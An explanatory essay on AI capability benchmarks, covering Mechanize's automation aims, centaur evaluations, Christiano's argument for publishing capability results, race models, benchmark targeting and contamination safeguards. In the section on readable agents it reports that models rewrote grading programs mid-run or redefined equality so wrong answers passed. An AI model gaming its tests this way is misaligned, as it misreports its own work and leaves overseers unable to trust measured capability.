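In August 2026 Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion to improve its models' coding, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million in April. Under the proposed terms, Mechanize would reportedly keep its technology, Google would get a non-exclusive licence, and some of the staff would help Google evaluate and develop models (凤凰网, *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年*, 2026). Google had completed the deal by 12 September, and Mechanize's chief executive, Tamay Besiroglu, had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (新浪网, 2026). At $1.5 billion, the price would be about $43 million for each of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff, which suggests that people who can write hard tasks with reliable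 graders are scarce.

### The founders' case for automating everything

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said Mechanize would produce work environments, benchmarks and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary jobs rather than scientific genius, and put the market at the $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. Technology executives had usually said they wanted to augment workers, according to *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

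The company began with software engineering. In May 2026 it also published a benchmark, GBA Eval, which gives an agent 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. A low score on such a test draws attention to a weakness that the company's other products could help a developer fix.

The founders had defended their goal in an October 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that full automation is inevitable because technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible. In 1876, for example, lawyers for two inventors filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The founders think societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. They put AI that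 replaces workers in the second group, because a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, whereas a person with a better vacuum cleaner still cleans one room at a time. They also think automation is desirable, because it could bring great wealth and cures that lengthen billions of lives.

Even if the founders are right that full automation will come, that isn't a reason to hurry it. They accept that governments may be able to delay a technology, and a ten-year delay would matter a great deal to someone in the middle of a career. In a rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute argues that people have also steered technology before. It calls for an AI equivalent of renewable energy, meaning powerful AI that still leaves room for people.

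The founders' account of wages is weaker. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Besiroglu told TechCrunch that pay could rise because people would be more valuable in jobs that AI can't do. If the company achieves its goal, there will be no such jobs. Besiroglu also said that people have other income, such as rents, dividends and welfare, but many workers own very little, and their welfare would depend on political decisions that nobody has made yet.

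### The reaction from people who had supported Epoch

Epoch was a nonprofit that had received money from Open Philanthropy, and many people who worried about AI had thought it was on their side. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor". Others suspected that Epoch's research had been helping to develop more capable AI all along. They objected that donors had paid for work to understand AI so that people could make it safer, and that the founders were now using what they had learned to speed up its development.

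Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, replied that working for a charity can't oblige someone to share its donors' aims forever. A critic answered that even if the duty is temporary, many people would object to someone who takes one side's money and then promptly goes to work for its opponents. Defenders pointed out that the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments for AI risk for years, and that the donors had received the research they paid for. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote that he too had become more sceptical of AI risk and on balance supported faster development, though his staff held a range of views.

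There is no public evidence that Mechanize used Epoch's private benchmarks, but its founders took their expertise with them, including Besiroglu's experience with FrontierMath. When a funder pays people to build difficult, automatically graded benchmarks, those people get better at making them, and keeping the test questions secret doesn't stop them from using that skill elsewhere.

The founders' timelines explain part of the disagreement. When they started the company, they didn't expect AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does until the 2040s. If they were right, better office automation would mainly affect the economy for many years. If such AI is close, their work leaves less time to make it safe.

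### Why a test of AI alone may favour replacement

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson named the general worry in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human. Brynjolfsson argued that engineers and businesses put too much effort into AI that imitates people and too little into AI that helps people do new things. He argued that workers can bargain for a share of the gains when AI extends their abilities, because they are still needed, but lose that power to the machines' owners when AI replaces them.

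A benchmark can push developers in this direction even if its makers don't intend it to. Suppose a company has two draft models for the invoice job. The first gets 60% of cases right but doesn't show which ones it got wrong, so the clerk has to recheck everything. The second gets only 50% right but marks every case it is unsure of, and a clerk working with it gets 95% right in half the usual time. A test of finished work would rank the first model higher. The Remote Labor Index pushes developers further in this direction by telling agents not to ask questions, which a good assistant often should do.

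In 2025, Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. *UpBench* (2025), which presents a benchmark of labour-market tasks, says such evaluations would let researchers measure how well AI collaborates and how much it adds to what people can do.

*CentaurEval* (2025) tries this with programming. Its tasks are supposed to be ones that neither a person nor an AI system can do best alone. They are hard for AI because of their complicated real-world context rather than difficult algorithms, and slow enough by hand that the person has a reason to delegate. The benefit to the person has to reach some minimum, δ:

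average score of person with AI − average score of person alone ≥ δ

Besides checking this condition, testers have to compare the pair with the AI alone. If a person scores 50, the AI 40 and the pair 80, the person gains 30 points and both partners are useful. If a later model scores 85 alone and 82 with the person, the person's gain rises to 32, although the person is now making the result worse. As models improve, tasks that need both partners will become harder to find.

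Joint tests are also slow, because testers need new participants for each new model and people differ in skill. People also differ in how much they trust the AI. *UpBench* cites research finding that letting people give feedback to a system could reduce their trust in it even when its accuracy improved. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that these difficulties can be overcome and that the goal is worth the effort.

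Joint tests may not be hard to train on. Developers can use a language model to play the human partner, and Mechanize already suggests tasks in which an agent has to question a simulated colleague. Barber and Denain found growing interest in environments with several rounds of conversation. A popular test of teamwork might also become a training target, but developers would then be training models to be better assistants.

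### Which tasks workers want to hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed American workers and ranked 844 tasks by how much the people who do them want AI agents to take them over. Workers welcomed this for some tasks, especially where it would free up time for more valuable work. Some objected to AI-made creative content, and one participant said, "I would never use AI to like replace artists." The occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for a disproportionately small share of language-model use.

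*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) surveyed 202 workers and 197 AI developers about 171 tasks in 22 occupations. Workers associated creativity, good feelings and autonomy more with the tasks most exposed to AI than with other tasks. The least exposed tasks more often involved meeting people and building relationships. If this is right, AI may take over some of the parts of a job that people enjoy as well as the routine ones.

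*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) appears to use the same workers, so it isn't an independent check, but it describes the sample in more detail. The researchers began with 10,131 mainly computer-based tasks and kept those that at least three participants knew well. They collected 620 ratings, or between three and four per task, which is enough to compare large groups of tasks but far too few to tell whether workers want to give up any particular one.

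Benchmark makers could use such surveys to choose tasks. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations largely by their workers' total earnings, which are a good guide to what employers could save but not to what workers would like help with. Surveys are also limited, because a clerk who would gladly hand over the dullest third of the job may feel differently if the employer then dismisses a third of the clerks.

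### Whether companies would automate the work anyway

Mechanize's founders would reply that wages, not benchmarks, create the demand for AI that does paid work. An employer can save a salary by replacing a worker, and some people in the software industry say that investors are much more interested in AI that replaces employees than in tools that help them. Barber and Denain quote an estimate that customers ask for training environments far more often than for benchmarks, which supports this reply because it suggests that most of the business doesn't depend on anyone publishing a score. A well-known score could still influence which jobs developers work on first.

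Another reply is that the public needs warning of job losses, and official statistics record them only after they happen. Tests of a person and an AI working together can't give this warning unless they also report how well the AI does alone, because a high joint score doesn't show whether the person is still needed. This is a good reason to keep testing AI alone, but not a reason to use only that score.

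OpenAI required occupations in GDPval to have at least 60% digital duties, so researchers could test whether benchmarks steer developers by comparing occupations just above that line with similar ones just below it. If GDPval influenced training, models should have improved faster since late 2025 at the work just above the line, whereas wages alone should produce no jump at 60%. Training on one office job probably helps with others, which would make the effect harder to see. Sellers' order books would be more direct evidence because they would show whether requests for a type of work rose after a prominent benchmark included it.

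To test Brynjolfsson's worry, researchers could score the same models alone and with people on the same tasks. If both tests rank the models in the same order, developers lose little by using the cheaper test. If the rankings differ, companies that choose models by their solo scores are passing over better assistants. To serve as an early warning, the scores would have to predict which occupations will lose jobs before employment figures show the losses, and early enough for workers or governments to act.

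## The argument over whether publishing capability measurements does more good than harm

A test of how well AI does paid work can warn people about job losses, but it can also show developers what to train on. Anyone who publishes a measurement of what AI can do faces the same trade-off, and people who want to reduce the risks of AI disagree about which effect is larger. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped start the testing group that became METR, guessed that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms. Some of his reasons have held up much better than others, and nobody has yet measured either the benefits or the harms.

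### Christiano's case for sharing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) wanted researchers to publish the tasks they give to AI agents, the results, and descriptions of what agents do well and badly. He even favored sharing small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results. The testing group, which was then withholding transcripts and the details of how its agents worked, had asked him to set out his views.

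Christiano saw several ways that a better understanding of AI capabilities could reduce risk. Developers who underestimate a model will spend too little on precautions, such as guarding it against theft. Even careful developers can go wrong if they mistakenly believe that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments mostly react to what AI can do, so they need to know its capabilities. He thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

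The potential harm is that people who learn how capable AI is will invest more in it, and that good tests will help researchers improve it. Christiano thought both effects were real but modest. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of their abilities, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Companies that want to move fast are already short of computing power and trained scientists, so additional interest in AI speeds them up less. He also doubted that better measurements lead researchers to new ideas much sooner. For instance, within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people had independently got it to write out its reasoning step by step, although the method didn't catch on until later.

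His overall "wild guess" was that the benefits of publishing were five to ten times as large as the harms. For example, if better understanding cut the risk by 20%, faster progress would add back only 2% to 4%. Even if he had overestimated the benefits by a factor of four, they would still exceed the harms. But he had no data on the size of either, and a critic who thinks nobody acts on warnings would put the benefits near zero.

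### One day now for half a day later

Christiano thought the harm was small partly because speeding up AI early can slow it down later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on the software that turns a model into an agent, many cheap improvements to that software would still be unmade. Companies would rush to make all of them once agents became profitable, so making some earlier would leave fewer to make during the rush.

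He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a day later on is worth about two days now, because researchers will be able to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, and because governments take more interest as AI improves. Measured in days at today's value, the net effect is

days returned × value of a later day − 1

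which is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. A dangerous system that would have arrived in 1,000 days arrives in 999.5. People have slightly less time to prepare, but more of it falls in the period when they can use it best.

Christiano was open to any number from 0 to 0.9 for the time returned. The table shows how much the result depends on that number and on the value of a later day.

| Days returned later | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
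|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Even if a later day is worth exactly two earlier ones, his range runs from losing a full day to gaining most of one. The calculation therefore shows only that acceleration might be harmless. One reader pointed out that it also assumes the next big advance won't be the dangerous one, since otherwise the returned time never comes. Another thought that early work on agents would teach people how to build better ones later, which would reduce the time returned.

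Christiano added in a footnote that the time returned must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day only makes it all happen a day earlier. Speeding up neglected areas returns some time later, while speeding up heavily funded ones loses more. The calculation has therefore become less favourable to agents since 2023, because companies now spend heavily on them, including through the contracts for training environments described in the previous section. If speeding up agents by a day now also lost a quarter of a day later, and a later day counted as two, the net effect would be −1.5.

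He thought the world would have been safer if somebody had built GPT-4 in 2012 at enormous expense, because further progress from there would have been slow and easy to regulate. But he didn't claim that faster progress was good in general, and by 2023 he considered further acceleration "negative in expectation", so the arithmetic is a weak defence of a benchmark that speeds up AI in 2026.

### Agents built from readable steps

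Christiano had another reason to worry less about agents like AutoGPT, a 2023 program in which a language model breaks a goal into steps and carries them out one at a time. A person could read each step and would probably approve of it. Nobody would be training the whole agent to maximise a measurable result, so it would be unlikely to learn to cheat. He thought agents might become as useful as people "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking".

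A critic replied that companies would instead train agents end to end, rewarding them for results on long, complicated tasks, and that such agents would be hard to check. Christiano expected that kind of training to make at most a marginal difference. The critic's prediction was much more accurate, as the trade in training environments shows.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that METR found serious reward hacking in more than 30% of its evaluation runs of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some models rewrote the grading program while it was running, and others changed what the computer counted as "equal", so that a wrong answer matched the right one. A reader of *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR couldn't give it a time horizon.

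Christiano was partly right about how agents would work. He expected models to gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools, and reasoning models have done so. People can still read much of what these models write, but humans no longer design the steps, and training rewards whatever gets the result.

Without the premise about readable steps, the claim that faster progress in agents is close to harmless has little support. The argument about using up easy improvements doesn't depend on that premise, but it assumes that agents are neglected, and they no longer are. The case for publishing results still holds. Christiano told readers that they could accept it while rejecting everything he had said about agents being safe, and he meant his ratio of five to ten to hold without any special allowance for agents. Reward hacking even strengthens one of his points, because developers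 who don't know that a model games its tests will overrate their precautions. His willingness to share details of agent design is now the hardest part of his position to defend, because those details can help people build the kind of agent he hoped to avoid.

### The case against

Opponents of capability benchmarks think that benchmarks speed up AI development by giving companies a clear target and a chance to be seen in first place, helping developers find out which changes work, and making investors more confident. The comparison with Moore's law is a version of the point about investors.

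There is good evidence that at least some developers aim to do well on benchmarks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of language models, describes the training of Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot, as "openly aimed at the agentic benchmark suite". In 2023 a reader of Christiano's post worried that companies would compete to do best on the testing group's tasks. The group replied that it had published only how many agents completed each task, which made it harder to compare models.

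Critics also disagree with Christiano about who learns from the results. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* describes AI risk as a conflict of interest, in which companies, investors and suppliers gain from automation while everyone else bears much of the risk. It argues that measurements currently help the side that gains, because that side can act on them by building or investing, while ordinary people who use AI every day already know roughly what it can do. The essay accepts that governments learn from measurements too, and considers this the best argument on the other side. It prefers tests that favour a safer kind of AI, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model, because a company that competes on those has to make its models easier to monitor.

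The most damaging objection is that nobody has a plan for acting on a warning. Nate Soares made it in reply to Cotra's survey, and others have since said more bluntly that when a benchmark reveals a new danger, people who work on safety raise concerns and those with the power to act ignore them. On this view, politicians respond to things they can see, such as an AI system that writes good software or a serious accident. If that is right, a capability benchmark does harm and almost no good.

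Supporters reply that the warning has to come before the plan. Many politicians oppose regulating AI because they don't expect AI to matter much. They might agree today to rules that take effect only if models reach a stated score, since they think no model will. Such rules need a defined score and a way to measure it. One supporter suggested asking politicians in advance which result would change their minds. Another doubted that politicians could predict their own reactions. That is a fair worry, but even a poor answer would give both sides more information than they have now.

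### When rivals can see each other's progress

Publishing a measurement also tells competitors how far ahead or behind they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied this with a mathematical model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Chance gives each state a research capability from the same range, and each then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level. The probability that the first state wins is

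e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. The winner then uses the technology. It works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster that harms both states equally. A state gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and less than 1 if its rival wins safely. The more hostile the states are, the less the loser gets.

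Suppose two states are equally capable and equally careful, and one of them lowers its safety level by 0.2. If it wins, a disaster is 20 percentage points more likely. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 1, to 77% if m is 6 and to 98% if m is 20. For bitter rivals, the better odds don't justify the added risk when m is 1, but they are tempting when m is 20.

Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to gain an edge when they learn they are close. If capabilities are secret, a weak state takes risks because it fears it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, this happened once m, the measure of decisiveness, passed 6.

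They give Cold War examples of both dangers. In the late 1950s the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force and hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly how close the two countries were in capability and started the space race.

Nobody knows how much a lead in the AI race matters. Kaliaperumal found that different companies' models led at different kinds of work in mid-2026, which suggests that a small lead matters little. A lead could matter much more if one company's AI sped up the company's research enough to leave the others behind. METR designed the time horizon to warn of this kind of acceleration, so publishing it could become more dangerous when the warning is most needed.

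The model covers only part of the dispute. It has two players who each make one choice, a single winner, and no voters, regulators or safety researchers who might learn from published results. In its basic form, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried letting the loser affect safety, which seems realistic for AI, and found that the race became more dangerous whatever the players knew. They warned readers in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum not to rely too much on any one model, including theirs.

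A newer model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is more favourable to openness. It has two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and once the leading company gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both companies race. At moderate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, and at high risk, racing is no longer stable. But if companies can hide new capabilities for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a company that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

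The conclusions differ mainly because companies in the newer model can respond to what they see. If companies choose only once, learning that a rival is close just adds temptation, but over time this information also lets a company catch a rival that breaks an agreement. Benchmarks of released models do little to expose such breaches, because a company would hide capabilities by not releasing them.

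Real people may not behave as either model assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised a participant's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. If executives react the same way, a public ranking could make companies near the bottom less careful.

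### Whether measured abilities improve faster

If benchmarks speed up AI by giving developers targets, the abilities that popular benchmarks measure should improve faster than others. Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration is consistent with this. Progress sped up on three of its four measures. On those three, separate straight lines for older models and reasoning models fit the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Epoch found no change of pace on the fourth measure, which used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. However, a change would be hard to detect because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

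This doesn't isolate the effect of benchmarks. Mathematics and programming have popular benchmarks, but computers can also check the answers, which makes both fields suitable for reinforcement learning whether or not anyone publishes a score. Companies can also sell programming skills. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also let models use much more computing power for each answer. WeirdML is itself a programming test scored by computer, so ease of checking alone can't explain why progress sped up on the other measures but not on WeirdML. Epoch suggests the reason is that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. WeirdML is also public, which suggests that publishing a benchmark isn't enough to make companies pursue it.

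*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) more directly compares models' performance on benchmarks that companies target with their performance on others. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and counts a benchmark as a target if at least one leading company has reported a score on it, which includes Cybench, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI but not WeirdML or TheAgentCompany. Using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, the researchers estimated each model's ability twice, once from nine targets and once from ten other tests. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the targets, or about two and a half months of progress at the average rate of 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

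That is reassuring about inflated scores, at least up to 2025, but it is little evidence about acceleration. If training for popular benchmarks makes a model better at everything, its measured ability will rise equally on both sets and the gap will be zero. A company may also train for a benchmark without ever reporting the result.

A case from July 2026 allows a more direct comparison. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%. Anthropic developed the model after the games' format became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of similar games run by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with two other leading models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on the previous Opus far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On one Witness game with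 an unfamiliar combination of rules, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with the model having been trained on puzzles of the same kind.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be a fluke and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning agreed that some of the gain was broad. He compared it with progress in programming, where models first mastered simple benchmarks and then, as people wrote harder ones, became useful in practice. If he is right, an inflated score may be the early stage of a real improvement. The case is better evidence that developers respond to a benchmark's format than the general rise in mathematics and programming scores, though it involves only one model, the two tests have different scales, and outsiders don't know what Anthropic trained the model on.

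To find out how much benchmarks matter, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without them. A hold-out set can reveal inflated scores, but not whether a benchmark sped up progress. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) uses a more helpful method. In 2012 a neural network did far better than expected on ImageNet, a contest in recognising pictures, and the paper estimates how many AI papers large technology firms would have published if that hadn't happened. The actual and predicted numbers were nearly the same until 2012, but by 2019 they differed by around 180 papers. This method still measures the effect of a surprising result rather than the effect of having the benchmark, and it counts papers, not what AI systems can do.

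An experiment would be far more informative than another trend line. Test makers could choose 20 skills that are equally valuable and equally easy to check, write a benchmark for each, and publish ten of the benchmarks, chosen at random. A year later, they would test new models on fresh private tasks for all 20 skills. If models had improved by 15 points on the published skills and 12 on the others, publication would have added about three points by steering developers. The experiment wouldn't measure any effect on investment, because extra money would improve both groups of skills. It would also undercount the steering effect if training on a published skill improved unpublished ones.

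### What would have to be true for each side

Christiano's claim that developers learn little is more convincing for scores than for tasks. A company can test its own models, so it learns mainly about its rivals from published scores. But OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath problems and later bought access to Epoch's checking programs, so it evidently valued well-made tasks. Outsiders do learn from scores, and so do experts such as Cotra, whose January forecast soon seemed too low to her. Critics may be right that anyone who uses AI has a fair idea of what it can do, but they concede that most people's impressions are about six months old, and time horizons triple in six months at METR's latest growth rate.

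The evidence is most mixed on whether warnings lead to action. Companies have written plans. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI that could compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI sets one at a model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. METR's November study suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is close to the company's threshold, though METR used a later baseline. Anthropic's response will be a better test of Soares's objection than any argument so far.

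Companies have sometimes acted on tests of specific dangers, as when Anthropic restricted a model that was very good at hacking. But OpenAI paused for two weeks in July 2026 after real damage had occurred, as the critics would have predicted. Calls for a slowdown have since come from people with the power to carry one out. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. They also report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to help. Capability measurements may have contributed to these calls, but so may the accidents, and the calls may not lead to a slowdown.

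The value of time matters only if benchmarks speed up AI. If they do, people who expect several more years before AI becomes very dangerous can hope to regain some of the lost time later and use it well. But anyone who thinks the next large advance could be the dangerous one should assume that they will regain none of it, so they lose a full day for each day lost now, however valuable a later day would have been.

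## What the cases share, where they differ and which design choices matter

The most debated benchmarks differ in who funded them, what they were for and how much of their content is public.

| Benchmark | Who built it and who paid | Stated aim | What is public | Special access for a developer | Can developers easily train on similar tasks? | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Chollet; he and Knoop set up the prize | Speed up AGI research | Training puzzles and some test puzzles | None known | Yes, for the first two versions | Startups and academics took up the problem; OpenAI trained on the public puzzles |
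| Cybench | Stanford; Open Philanthropy paid | Early warning of AI hacking | Everything | None needed | Yes, from hacking contests | Governments and companies used it in safety tests |
| TheAgentCompany | Carnegie Mellon and others; Open Philanthropy helped pay | Measure agents' office work | Everything | None needed | Yes | Other researchers built on it |
| Time horizon | METR, a nonprofit | Warn of AI that can do AI research | Scores and about 15% of tasks | None known | Fairly easily | Investors and forecasters cite it; METR uses it to assess risk |
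| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 4 | Epoch AI; OpenAI paid | Measure mathematical ability | A few sample problems | OpenAI has most questions and solutions | Yes, at a price | OpenAI featured its scores in launches |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Give scientists and policymakers a reference point | 2,500 questions with answers | None known | Yes, by paying experts | Companies quote their scores |
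| WMDP | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academics | Measure and remove hazardous knowledge | 3,668 questions | None needed | Yes, but the safer score is the lower one | Researchers developed ways to remove knowledge |
| GDPval | OpenAI | Show how well AI does office work | 220 of 1,320 tasks | OpenAI owns it | Yes, in simulated offices | None known on training |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Common evidence about automation | 10 of 240 projects | None known | Less easily, because people judge the work | None known on training |

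A benchmark maker's purpose has had little influence on how companies use the benchmark. Chollet and Knoop wanted ARC to speed up research and the Center for AI Safety wanted Humanity's Last Exam to inform policymakers, but companies quote both in much the same way when they launch a model. WMDP and Cybench differ because a lower WMDP score indicates a safer model, and xAI reported its Cybench score as evidence about how dangerous its model is.

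Most of the documented effects concern publicity. Anyone can read a launch announcement, but companies keep their training data secret, so "none known" in the last column is only weak evidence that a benchmark had no effect on training. Outsiders know more about ARC because OpenAI disclosed that it had trained on the puzzles and Gemini's written reasoning showed familiarity with them.

Benchmarks that a computer can mark have also tended to saturate sooner. The best systems have come close to perfect scores on the original ARC puzzles, Cybench and FrontierMath's Tier 4, but completed only about 16% of the Remote Labor Index projects, which people judge. But the best model solved only two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, even though a computer checks every proof, and the best model in GDPval's first results was almost level with professionals, even though people judge the work. Automatic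 marking helps a developer only if its models sometimes succeed, so difficulty matters as well.

### Private tasks, hold-out sets and marker strings

A benchmark can influence developers who train on its tasks, train on similar ones, use it to choose between draft models or compete for a good headline. Its scores can also attract investors. Most precautions deal with only one or two of these.

Keeping the tasks private stops developers from training on them. It also stops developers from testing each new version of a system whenever they like, though the benchmark's maker can still run such tests for them. There is some evidence that privacy keeps scores from being inflated. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq, the company whose software improved Gemini's ARC results, saw many language models do much worse on semi-private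 puzzles than on public ones. The organisers show the semi-private puzzles to commercial models during tests but don't publish them. Poetiq expected its own score on the first ARC benchmark to drop on the semi-private puzzles too.

Keeping a test private does little to protect it against training on similar tasks. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues described "new forms of benchmark contamination", which they linked to how much of the test a model's existing knowledge covers. A new kind of task is harder to prepare for. After ARC changed from static puzzles to games in March 2026, the organisers studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both models scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, so the change delayed high scores by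 about half a year.

Privacy also hides mistakes, as FrontierMath's long-unnoticed errors showed. Epoch AI had published only 12 of the original 350 problems.

A hold-out set lets outsiders check whether a developer's score is inflated, though it doesn't prevent anything by itself. FrontierMath's hold-out problems gave fairly good evidence that OpenAI's models had not memorised the benchmark. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that set off the dispute, Besiroglu wrote that AI companies "benefit greatly from having truly uncontaminated test sets". He meant to reassure readers that OpenAI had a reason to keep its promise. It is a good reason, but developers value a clean test partly because it shows which changes to a model work. A trustworthy benchmark could therefore speed up research more than a contaminated one.

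Marker strings, usually called canary strings, are used for benchmarks that are already public. The maker puts a long, unique code in every file and asks people to include it wherever they discuss the tasks. Developers can then remove any document that contains the code before training a model. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests from 2022.

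The method depends on everyone's cooperation and has worked poorly. Users have got both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce the BIG-bench code, so the developers had evidently trained on some pages that contained it. Those pages may have discussed the code without including any test questions. But people can also copy a question without the code, and the filter would miss that copy. A developer can catch such copies by searching its data for the questions, as Google reportedly does. Both filters guard against accidents but would not stop a company that wanted to train on the test or on similar tasks.

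### Leaderboards and merged indices

METR's decision not to publish a leaderboard has probably had little effect, because people use the scores to rank the models themselves. A benchmark maker could prevent this only by not naming the models, which would make the results much less useful as a warning.

Merging many benchmarks into one index makes it less worthwhile to train for any single test. In a simple average of 20 tests, a 30-point gain on one test raises the average by only 1.5 points. The Epoch Capabilities Index is more complicated than an average, but it also limits the effect of each test. Companies can still publicize their index scores, and investors can still follow the trend. An index also gives a vaguer warning, since a higher score could come from better programming or from more knowledge of biology.

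Merging tests into one index can't remove an advantage that a model has on most of them. METR ran into this problem when it used Anthropic's own version of the index to measure how much progress had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One of METR's two explanations was that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If so, tuning still raises scores on a merged index. METR also noted that the tests in Anthropic's index were increasingly saturated.

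### Open-source prizes and published terms

The ARC Prize's open-source rule is meant to spread methods, and it does. ARC Prize reports that 1,455 teams entered after the organisers tightened the rule in 2025, almost the same number as the year before, so the change doesn't seem to have put people off. Even MindsAI, which had kept its 2024 method secret, complied and won third place and $5,000, according to ARC Prize's results.

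This rule adds to the risk of acceleration, since other developers can use whatever the winners publish. It also doesn't limit advertising. NVIDIA announced its team's win in 2025 as "a breakthrough in scalable, economical AGI-style reasoning". Large companies that don't want the prize money can ignore the rule.

Disclosing who paid for a benchmark and who can see it lets readers judge how far to trust a score, and lets contributors refuse to take part. Disclosure takes little effort, and the FrontierMath dispute showed what can happen without it. But it doesn't stop developers from training on a benchmark or advertising their scores. OpenAI still gave its FrontierMath score near the top of its GPT-6 Astra announcement after it became public that the company had paid for the problems.

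But disclosure can't make a tester independent. METR states on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and let it use them for free. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because this access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios they now get days instead of weeks to study a new model.

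### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Benchmark makers can also delay a release or restrict it to people they trust. Delaying tasks works better than delaying results. Once the leading models can solve every task in a benchmark, publishing the tasks teaches the leading companies little and lets outsiders check the earlier scores, though it may still help developers further behind. Delayed results are less useful as warnings. At METR's latest growth rate, a time horizon published six months late would be about a third of the current one by the time it came out.

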